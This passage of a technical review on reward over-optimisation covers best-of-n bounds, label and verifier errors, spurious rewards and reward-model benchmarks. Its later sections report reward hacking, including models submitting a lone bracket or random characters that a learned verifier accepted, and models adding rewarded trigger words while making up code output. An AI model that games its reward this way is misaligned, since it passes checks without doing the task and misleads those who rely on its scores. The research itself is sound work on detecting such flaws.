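The proof bounds the gain twice. For the KL limit, it uses an inequality that holds for any function f:

average of f after steering ≤ K + log(average of exp(f) before steering)

Let f be t(R − μ), where R is now the gold reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. Before steering, the choice is independent of the rewards, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

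The data limit arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about any other response, so its expected reward is μ. No method can do better than choosing the best admissible response in the data, which contain at most 2pM admissible responses on average. By a calculation like the one above, the expected maximum of N normal rewards exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2 log N). The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing a response with average reward.

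Aouad and colleagues also give a method that comes close to this bound. It compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which uses at most M comparisons and reveals their full ranking. It then draws about exp(K) of the admissible responses at random and returns the highest-ranked one. When the budgets are large, the gain is close to σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}). Since log √(2M) is half of log 2M, this is below the upper bound by a factor of at most about √2. Noisy labels require more comparisons but don't change the form of the result, because each response takes part in many comparisons and the noise averages out.

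The table shows the data limit for two values of p, along with the n at which best-of-n reaches the same KL divergence:

| Comparisons | p = 1: limit on gain | p = 1: matching n | p = 0.005: limit on gain | p = 0.005: matching n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.77σ | 3,300 | 1.97σ | 18 |
| 6,000 | 4.33σ | 33,000 | 2.87σ | 165 |
| 60,000 | 4.84σ | 326,000 | 3.58σ | 1,630 |
| 300,000 | 5.16σ | 1.6 million | 4.00σ | 8,160 |

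Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the limit on true quality by only 37% when p = 1 and doubles it when p = 0.005. The matching n, the number of samples the data can support, grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Sampling beyond that n can't raise the limit, even if the proxy score keeps rising.

An exact reward such as a word count has no data limit, because it needs no comparisons. Only the bound σ√(2K) remains, and it always rises with stronger steering. For best-of-100 this bound is 2.69σ, close to the 2.51σ that an exact score achieves when quality is normally distributed. A team that tunes n on a word count will therefore conclude that more samples are always better, and it can't learn from that experiment where a learned reward would stop helping.

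### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues tested their formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the team split these into 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they used each proxy to choose the best of n responses, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score the chosen responses reached at any n.

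These peak scores were close to linear in √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this fit explained 99.2% of the variance, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. The pattern also held when the team replaced best-of-n with an approximation of the tilted distribution. When they added noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, the fit still explained about 95% or more of the variance.

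This is strong evidence that returns to preference data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the square root. Plain log M explained 99.0% of the variance for the smallest proxy, and when the labels were noisy it explained slightly more than √(log M) did. The two functions have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Over that range, a straight line in log M that matches √(log M) at both endpoints differs from it by at most 4% of the total rise. Statistical tests did favour the square root for the two larger proxies with exact labels.

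The experiment is also only loosely connected to the theory. Best-of-8,192 has a KL divergence of 8.0 nats. With p = 1, the data limit would exceed this after about 1,500 comparisons, and more data would no longer raise the bound. The measured peaks kept rising, so if the data limit is the explanation, p must be about 0.005 or less. But nobody measured p, and its meaning here is unclear. All the test prompts were new, so none of their responses had appeared in the comparisons, and in the simplified model a proxy could have learned nothing about them. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of how well preferences generalise across prompts. In practice it represents everything the reward model learns that applies to new text.

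The variety of prompts and the length of training also increased with the amount of data. The team enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Each training update used 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest 500. Some of the improvement may have come from greater variety or longer training. Gao and colleagues found that repeated passes didn't help, which is evidence against longer training as the main cause, but they tested much older models.

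In the formula, the gold score levels off, whereas Gao and colleagues found that it falls. The results differ because Aouad and colleagues' proof uses an ideal proxy, which gives each response its expected gold reward given all the comparisons. A policy's average proxy score then equals its average gold score, so steering harder can't raise one and lower the other. A trained network can be confidently wrong about responses it has little evidence about, and then the gold score can fall.

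*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a related model in which the fall in true reward can be much worse. It assumes that a policy chosen without any information does much better than one that skilfully pursues an arbitrary goal. For example, a robot with an untrained controller falls over, while a very capable robot with a random goal might do great damage. Under this assumption, a sufficiently capable optimiser does worse than the uninformed policy unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. But if the optimisation is weak enough, even a proxy with very little information can improve on the uninformed policy, a result the paper calls Goldilocks' Law. In Aouad and colleagues' model, the base policy has no such initial advantage, because its choices are only as good as the average response.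 Real language models do have this advantage, since almost any response they write is better than a random string of tokens, and steering far from the base model risks losing it.

### Checks against human judgement

The gold reward is itself a learned model and makes mistakes. One of Gao and colleagues' sample prompts is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado, and its gold score of −0.34 revealed the proxy's mistake. But best-of-30,000 returned an answer about a pothole with a gold score of 0.55, so on this prompt alone it would have looked like an improvement over "A sponge".

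This design can't detect a mistake that the gold model shares with the proxy. In the previous section's example, steering at λ = 0.5 raised the learned score by 1.87 and lowered true quality by 0.86. A gold model that overrated flattering nonsense as the learned reward did would have shown the same gain. There is reason to expect some shared mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mistakes are also more similar among more accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. Gao and colleagues built all their reward models on GPT-3, and they list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model from the Llama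 family and proxies from the Qwen family, which probably reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), a reward model's accuracy predicted the loss after best-of-n much less well when the proxy and gold models differed in training data than when they differed in size and type. A finding about one kind of gap may therefore not hold for another, and the gap between a reward model and people could be of yet another kind.

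Two years before Gao and colleagues, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found a similar rise and fall in quality with people as the judges. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, they trained models to summarise Reddit posts using a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, and varied the KL penalty to change the strength of optimisation. Labellers compared the results with summaries written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the labellers' preference for them fell while the reward model predicted further gains, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. PPO and best-of-n produced summaries of similar quality at the same proxy score, though PPO had moved further from the base model, which also agrees with the later results.

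They also ran best-of-n with a hand-written reward, ROUGE, a formula that scores a summary by how much its wording overlaps with a reference summary. With up to 2,048 samples, quality peaked earlier under ROUGE than under any of the learned rewards, and at a much lower level. ROUGE has no data limit in Aouad and colleagues' sense, since its score is exact, but it measures overlap in wording rather than quality.

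Their results on data size are also consistent with slow returns. Each doubling of the number of human comparisons, between 8,000 and 64,000, raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. Accuracy therefore grew with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though accuracy is not the same as the gain from steering.

A sharper test of the stand-in comes from Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*. They steered a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with reward models trained on three kinds of labels for 10,000 instructions. The first came from crowdworkers. The second came from a pool of 13 simulated annotators, made from different language models and prompts, with 25% of the labels flipped at random. The third came from GPT-4 with a single prompt. To measure variability, the team calculated how often one label from a source disagreed with the majority of three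 others. They also asked people to compare the PPO models trained on each kind of label with Davinci003, an OpenAI model:

| Source of labels | Variability | Over-optimisation observed? | Human win rate after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes | 55% |
| Simulated pool with flipped labels | 0.43 | Yes | 43% |
| GPT-4, one prompt | 0.10 | No | 50% |

The unsteered model had a win rate of 44%.

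GPT-4's labels agreed with the majority of human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as another person's did (66%). Yet with GPT-4's labels, the win rate kept rising at optimisation strengths where it had already declined with human labels. Dubois and colleagues call this a "false conclusion" about how long one can optimise. GPT-4's labels also made best-of-1,024 look much better than PPO, contrary to the results with human labels. Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which is then easier to over-optimise.

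Consistent labels don't prevent over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues' gold model labelled consistently, and they still found a peak, with small proxies and up to 60,000 samples. But experiments with consistent labels probably overestimate how strongly a developer can steer with the same number of human labels. Aouad and colleagues partly addressed this by changing a third of the labels, and they found a similar pattern. However, their noise was independent for each pair, while people can share the same mistakes.

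The simulated pool was good at ranking methods. Across eleven systems, the rank correlation between simulated and human win rates was 0.98, or 0.94 for only the systems the team had trained itself. The pool was much less reliable at predicting the size of the gains. PPO trained on simulated labels raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8% according to the simulated judges. Human judges gave the best such model a win rate of 43%, no better than they gave the model before steering. A team could therefore use the simulation to choose PPO but might still have to train it again on human labels to get any benefit.

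Learned rewards can also be tested without a gold model, on tasks whose answers a program can check. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, with 32 responses per prompt. The tasks covered mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction following. Correctness rarely fell as the number of responses, n, grew, and it did so only in programming. The team also had four reward models choose among 256 answers to each mathematics problem, and found no statistically clear fall when the models received both the question and the answer. When one of them received only the answer, correctness on the harder problem set peaked at four samples and was 6 percentage points lower by 256. There was no clear fall when that model received a masked question with the answer, so the missing information was not enough to explain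 the fall.

These results are more reassuring than the gold-model experiments, but they cover far fewer samples. Gui and colleagues prove that if a reward model misjudges only the top fraction δ of responses to a prompt, the effect on best-of-n is at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of the true reward. If the model misjudges only the top 0.1%, this limit is 3% of the range with 32 samples and 63% with 1,000. A reward model could therefore pass every test with 32 samples and still fail badly with the 1,024 that Kanai and colleagues used.

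## Random noise, systematic error and the spread of scores

Researchers often use "noise" for any error in a reward, which groups together three problems with different remedies. Label noise occurs when people disagree about which response is better or contradict their own earlier choices. Scoring noise occurs when a judge gives the same response different scores, such as a 6 and then an 8, as can happen when a language model samples its verdict. Systematic error occurs when a reward model consistently overrates or underrates a certain kind of response, for example by adding points for bullet lists.

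Scoring the same response many times and averaging removes only scoring noise. Suppose answer A has a true quality of 2 and answer B a true quality of 1, and each time a judge scores an answer, it adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A second judge has the same random error but also adds 1.5 points to B, because B contains a bullet list. The table gives the chance that each judge's average score puts A first:

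| Scores averaged per answer | Random error only | Random error plus 1.5 points for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 36% |
| 4 | 92% | 24% |
| 16 | 99.8% | 8% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 0.02% |

The second judge turns A's true lead of 1 into a deficit of 0.5, so averaging only makes it more reliably wrong.

Collecting more labels reduces label noise if the raters' mistakes are independent. Once trained, however, an ordinary reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so any label noise left in its weights behaves like systematic error, and rescoring the text doesn't reduce it. Independent mistakes also compress the scores. If raters reverse 20% of labels at random, a response that should win 95% of comparisons wins only 77%, and the Bradley–Terry gap between the two scores shrinks from 2.9 to 1.2. The order is still correct, but the smaller gap can slow the language model's training.

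### False negatives and false positives

A pass/fail reward can reject a correct response (a false negative), which wastes it, or accept an incorrect one (a false positive), and training can then make such incorrect responses more common. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in verifiable rewards. In one study, which used the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as verifier rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Rule-based checkers mostly fail on notation. For example, a checker that compares strings treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers.

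If the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct, one number summarises both error rates. A correct response has an average reward of 1 minus the false-negative rate, and an incorrect one has an average reward equal to the false-positive rate. The difference is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

which is 0.90 for the rule-based checker above and 0.50 for the language model. Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. This algorithm samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives each one an advantage,

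A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing, so only the gap in average reward between correct and incorrect responses, J, determines the direction of training.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models this process mathematically and concludes that random errors mainly slow learning as long as J is above zero. At zero the reward carries no information, and below zero it favours wrong answers. Experiments on programming tasks reproduced the boundary at zero. The two kinds of error have slightly different effects, though. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3, models scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for an exact reward.

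With a KL penalty, random errors can also lower the final result, because they shrink the reward, which has the same effect as raising λ. At J = 0.5, the best policy is the same as with an exact reward and twice the λ, and more training doesn't change that.

### Adding random errors to an exact reward

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how the arrangement of random errors affects training. They trained Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 374 short Python problems. The exact reward was the share of three unit tests that a program passed, with a small penalty for failing to produce a code block. The team reversed 10% of the test outcomes in four different ways and evaluated the models on 90 other problems with the exact reward:

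| Errors during training | Best score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.487 |
| None | 0.900 |
| All outcomes for a whole group of responses | 0.891 |
| One test's outcome for every response in a group | 0.893 |
| All outcomes for a single response | 0.864 |
| Individual outcomes | 0.854 |

All four kinds of error occurred at the same rate, but those that affected a whole group did less damage. If one response in a group of four is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. Reversing every reward in the group flips the sign of every advantage. If this happens 10% of the time, the average advantages are still 80% of the correct ones. Errors on single responses can instead put a bad program above a good one within a group. The team warns that the results do not prove which arrangement is worse in general, since the two harsher settings had only two training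 runs each.

When the errors reversed whole groups, scores late in training stayed within 1 point of the clean result at error rates up to 20%. They were 2 points lower at 30% and fell much further at 40% and above. With so few test problems and runs, the true loss at 20% could plausibly be almost 3 points. A learned reward repeats its mistakes, but the team drew new errors each time the model returned to a problem, so the next pass could undo a mistake made in the last.

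Plesner and colleagues then replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model reached 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the trained model peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652, although the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the passing outcomes, so false negatives can't explain the difference. The smaller judge was wrong more often when it predicted a pass, but with one run per judge, the experiment doesn't show that these errors caused the decline.

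Other random-error experiments gave less consistent results. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at an error rate of only 30%, where J is still 0.4. In a different study, which used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points depending on the model. That study did not use clipping, a common way to limit the size of each update, and restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points. The error rate that one model tolerates is therefore weak evidence of what another will tolerate.

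### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A random error can affect a correct or incorrect response regardless of what it looks like, so the model can't learn to cause it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with systematic ones. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can check exactly. They added one kind of error at a time to the training reward and tracked true accuracy.

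Random errors delayed learning, but final accuracy was usually similar. Rejecting correct answers that used a common mathematical format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid the format. Gupta and Joshi note that when the reward rejected all answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

False positives did lasting damage. When the reward accepted answers close to the true sum, the models improved at first and then stopped improving. By about step 50, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass, so almost all responses earned the same reward and the models had nothing left to learn from. Two other rewards accepted any response that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with the exact reward, 64.3% with the reward that accepted "Certainly", and 0.6% with the reward that accepted "python".

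When the models added these words, the rest of their answers changed too. Responses that began with "Certainly!" usually still did the arithmetic, but with "python", the models wrote code that they could not run and made up its output. The damage depended on how much extra reward the word earned and how often the model used it before training. When a trigger word was rewarded only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

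The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly, since a model could collapse even when false positives were very rare at first. Egashira and colleagues also found that a reward that accepted errors on only one side of the correct answer could cause a collapse, while one that accepted errors on both sides caused only a plateau, even though the second reward makes strictly more mistakes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* shows that what a developer observes during training is generally not enough to detect the wrong answers that a verifier accepts, so detecting them takes separate checks of correctness.

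Some false positives are harmless in practice. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy under better tests. The share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps, apparently because the model had not found a reliable way to produce such programs.

### Random rewards that raised test scores

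In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, with five different rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the MATH-500 problems.

| Response earns a reward if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| Its answer matches the most common of 64 sampled answers | 27.1 |
| Its answer matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
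| A coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| It puts an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip, which contain no information about mathematics, produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. A team that tested a new training method only on this model could have credited its reward with an improvement that the reward did not cause. That weakens even the first premise of the argument for transfer, that the method raised a known reward. The obvious control is to train the same model with random rewards.

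The effect did not carry over to most other models. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models generally did not improve or got worse with random and incorrect rewards. The effect was also much weaker on problems that Qwen2.5-Math can't have seen. On the 2025 AIME competition, written after the model's training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

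Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to the model's existing habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 answers contained code, which it could not run. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training, but the same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

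Rewarding only the word "python" also improved Qwen2.5-Math, although rewarding this word had destroyed the accuracy of the models that Egashira and colleagues trained. The reward encouraged a habit that worked for Qwen2.5-Math on its task, but the habit it encouraged in the other models didn't work on theirs. Judging a mistaken reward therefore requires knowing which behaviour it will make more common.

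### Why a coin flip might help

Random rewards give every response an average advantage of zero, so it is still unclear why they would encourage a useful habit. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping favours what the model already tends to do. In their set-up, an update gets no further benefit from raising a token's probability once it has multiplied that probability by 1.2. A token with probability 0.5 can therefore gain 0.1 before reaching the limit, while one with probability 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Without clipping, scores did not show the same steady improvement and rose or fell by chance across repeated runs.

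*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes this. In its runs on the same model, random rewards often improved accuracy without clipping and could lower it with clipping. The paper also calculates that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times larger than the clipping correction. That does not settle the question, because the calculation compares typical sizes rather than averages. The unclipped part points in random directions and averages out over many updates, so a much smaller but consistent bias could still accumulate. The conflicting experiments are harder to dismiss, though results vary so much between runs that a handful of them is weak evidence for either side.

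Another possibility is that the model had memorised the test. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B for 3.8%. On a clean set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with uninformative rewards makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. This would explain why random rewards did so little on AIME 2025.

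Memorisation is probably not the whole explanation. Chen and colleagues trained a version of Llama 8B, which had learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, with random rewards. Its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, although training without clipping later became unstable. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have seen the test, did not improve in the same way. They conclude that strong models benefit more. However, the models used to produce this version of Llama had also seen MATH-500 problems, so memorisation may still have contributed to the gains, even though the experiment shows that it isn't sufficient to produce them.

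Their theory gives the average credit that correct responses lose when rewards are random. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 units if 8 responses are correct and 1.75 if 14 are, but it is also 1.75 if only 2 are. In each case, the loss equals all the credit that an exact reward would have given. The calculation may help explain why strong models fluctuate less during training, but it doesn't explain why they improve.

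*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) examines how the starting model and the prompt affect training with random rewards. It trained versions of OLMo 2 from different stages of development. Two versions changed by different amounts even when the responses and rewards were identical. Training on strings of random tokens also had sharply different results depending on whether a mathematics instruction came before the strings. On this account, the prompt brings out a useful behaviour and some of the random updates happen to reinforce it.

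By February 2026, Shao and colleagues had revised their paper to warn that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without any real improvement in capability.

### Labels that are wrong every time

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reexamined the supposedly incorrect labels from *Spurious Rewards*. In a sample of 20, 8 were correct, usually because a problem had several valid answers or the checker had missed an equivalent form. They used GPT-5 Pro, an equivalence checker, an AI judge and manual checks to remove 16.4% of the full dataset, leaving 12,769 problems with labels that were almost certainly wrong.

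On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9 points lower when trained on these labels than when trained on correct ones, and about the same as when rewarded only for the answer's format. The original study had found a gap of 5 points. Training made the model more consistent but didn't enable it to solve more problems. It still beat the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem, but scored up to 6.1 points lower when each had several.

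The two studies used different kinds of error, which may be why these results seem to contradict the title of Plesner and colleagues' paper. Plesner's team reversed rewards at random and chose new ones to reverse on every pass. Zhu and Kang gave each mislabelled problem one wrong answer, taken from the model's own mistakes, and kept it throughout training, so the reward pushed the model towards a specific error it already tended to make. Averaged over several benchmarks, accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels rose, by 1.5 points when 10% were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were.

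They also replaced each answer with a random whole number, which pushed accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. With a wrong label, only an incorrect response can earn the reward, so J is below zero, whereas a coin flip rewards correct and incorrect responses equally often and makes J zero. J is also below zero for the model-generated wrong labels, yet they did much less harm, perhaps because plausible wrong answers still reward proper formatting and mostly sound reasoning.

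The team also tested mistakes made by people. They took 600 questions from a dataset for translating ordinary language into database queries, and corrected the errors they found in 372 of them. Across five base models, training on the original versions gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. The reward was still a program that ran an exact comparison, but people had supplied the reference answers.

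### Correct rankings that train slowly

Training a language model can be slow even with an accurate reward model if the model's responses get very similar scores, because small differences barely affect a policy-gradient update. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures this with reward variance, which is how widely the scores of the language model's responses to a prompt spread around their average. The paper proves that the minimum time needed to improve the language model grows with the inverse cube root of the average variance. Reducing the variance a thousandfold therefore raises this minimum tenfold. The result applies to improvements in the true reward as well as the learned one.

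To test this, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with several rewards on the same scale. A larger reward model served as the truth. They trained the smaller reward models on comparisons of the Pythia model's own responses, responses from an existing dataset, or a mixture, and added a version of the true reward with the same ranking but compressed scores. These four show the range:

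| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on own responses | Accuracy on dataset responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on dataset responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward raised true quality much more slowly than the less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the learned rewards did better than the true reward. With longer training, quality under the learned rewards levelled off sooner and could fall. A short experiment may therefore lead researchers to choose a reward that they would reject after a longer one.

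After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own responses. The second figure is negative partly because the researchers deliberately included a perfectly accurate reward with low variance. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. High variance alone is not enough either. In a second experiment, the public reward model with the highest variance was inaccurate, and it produced the largest gain in its own score but not in true quality.

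The main experiment used an algorithm that does not divide by the group's standard deviation. GRPO does, so shrinking all the scores in a group by the same factor has almost no effect on it. But the division also magnifies unimportant differences. If three responses score 0.50 and the fourth scores 0.51, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.73, exactly as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. If the 0.01 difference is only an error, GRPO trains on it as strongly as it would on a real difference. Best-of-n does not have this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, and a perfectly accurate reward is always the best choice for it.

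### How well benchmarks predict the result

Developers usually choose reward models by their accuracy on public benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared these benchmark scores with the results of steering. Among eight strong reward models in one group, benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the language models trained with them by PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score gave the best PPO result. Across the eight, the correlation between benchmark score and steering result is −0.22 for PPO and 0.35 for best-of-n, though the PPO results were so similar that there was little variation to predict.

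Reward model benchmarks differ in how well they predict training results. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used GRPO to train the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each of 17 reward models. Accuracy on the paper's own cultural benchmark explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, compared with less than 10% for M-RewardBench, an existing multilingual benchmark.

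*R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. On one benchmark, their accuracy ranged only from 73% to 76% and had a correlation of 0.37 with performance after training. A stricter score, which also depended on whether the reasons were sound, had a correlation of 0.95. A reward model can pick the right response for a bad reason, such as its length, and will then misjudge other responses for the same reason. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores predict the results of best-of-n and PPO better than other benchmarks do.

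In each of the last three cases, the better predictor was the one the paper proposed, so independent tests would be more convincing. Any single ranking of reward models is also of limited use. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama models, and the best reward model depended on which language model was being trained. A reward model's scores can be well spread on one language model's responses and nearly equal on another's.

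## How trained models exploit learned verifiers and judges

Researchers deliberately added most of the harmful reward errors in the previous section, such as credit for the word "python". Learned verifiers and judges also have unintended flaws, and a language model can find them during training. Two sets of experiments show how, one with verifiers that compare answers with a reference and one with judges that apply written criteria.

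### One training method, several answer checkers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained the same model with the same algorithm and changed only the checker that scored its answers. They first tested the checkers outside of training. They collected 8,000 answers to mathematics problems and had GPT-4o label whether each one matched the reference answer. They then ran three popular rule-based checkers on the answers from one strong model.

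When a rule-based checker accepted an answer, the answer was correct about 99% of the time or more. The simplest checker, which mostly compares strings, recognised only 86% of the correct answers, and the one the team later used for training recognised 93%. A typical mistake was to reject 45° when the reference answer was π/4. The checkers missed more correct answers on harder problems, and on a set of general science questions they recognised only 35% to 58%.

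The team then built a hybrid verifier, in which rules check every answer and a language model rechecks the ones they reject. The language model had 1.5 billion parameters and no special training in verification. On DeepScaleR, the dataset for the main experiment, the hybrid accepted 96.8% of correct answers, up from 93.5% with rules alone. Its precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) fell from 99.5% to 98.6%.

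Next they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model, using GRPO with no KL penalty. When rules alone supplied the reward, the model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 55.0. With the hybrid verifier, it reached 57.3, but training took about 26% longer.

Fine-tuning made the small language model a more accurate verifier, but the model being trained learned to exploit it. The researchers fine-tuned the verifier on about 20,000 of its own verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's. Among answers that the rules had rejected, it then recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%. Training with this verifier looked normal for about 450 iterations. Then the reward rose sharply, while the score from GPT-4o, which served as the gold reward, fell steeply. The trained model had largely stopped solving problems and was submitting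 a single symbol, such as "{", or long strings of random characters, which the verifier accepted. In one case, the verifier's written reasoning treated the lone bracket as a set containing the correct answer, which the verifier had been given as the reference.

The hybrid's rules gave no protection, because a lone bracket fails every rule and the language model then makes the final decision.

The team repeated the experiment on a second mathematics dataset, Skywork-OR1, and on WebInstruct-Verified, which covers general science. They also tried General-Verifier, a verifier that another group had fine-tuned:

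| Checker during training | DeepScaleR (mathematics) | Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | WebInstruct (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules + untuned model | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules + the team's fine-tuned verifier | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Rules + General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show the collapse at the end. Even the best checkpoint trained with the team's fine-tuned verifier was no better on science questions than the model before training. General-Verifier is also a fine-tuned model that writes out its reasoning, but it did well on all three datasets, so fine-tuning a verifier doesn't always make it exploitable.

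To look for weaknesses, Huang and colleagues gave a range of verifiers 13 kinds of worthless answer to 471 problems, including empty symbols, random characters and bare claims to be correct. Their own verifier accepted 18.8% of these answers on average, the untuned model 12.3% and General-Verifier 7.7%. Larger models usually did better, but a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model still accepted 12.0%. Two versions of xVerify were the most robust, accepting 0.1% and 0.4%. xVerify is a discriminative verifier, which means it gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning.

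The researchers then trained with the larger, 3-billion-parameter xVerify model as the second opinion. Over 550 steps, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score at the checkpoints they report, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose to 21.7%, slightly above the 20.4% for the untuned hybrid. They suggest that a verifier that writes out its reasoning can be misled partway through, and that a discriminative verifier avoids this because it writes no reasoning. This is plausible, but xVerify also differs from the exploited verifier in size and training data, and each verifier had only one run per dataset.

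GPT-4o is itself an AI model, so its judgments are of limited reliability as the gold reward. It agreed closely with two human annotators on 1,000 answers, but these were ordinary answers, not outputs from a collapsing training run. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and stock opening phrases got GPT-4o to accept wrong answers 14.6% of the time on average. If the gold reward was sometimes fooled too, the true gap was wider than the measured one. The fall in benchmark accuracy is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how GPT-4o judges nonsensical answers. The claim that the fine-tuned verifier was more accurate does depend on GPT-4o, which labeled both the verifier's training data and its test data.

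### From a flaw to an exploit

The untuned verifier accepted worthless answers fairly often, yet the trained model never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that their model was too weak to find the flaws. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a more precise account. Training can reinforce a worthless answer only if the model sometimes writes it and the verifier then accepts it. They multiply the two rates to get a pattern's exposure, the number of rewards it would earn in each training step at the start:

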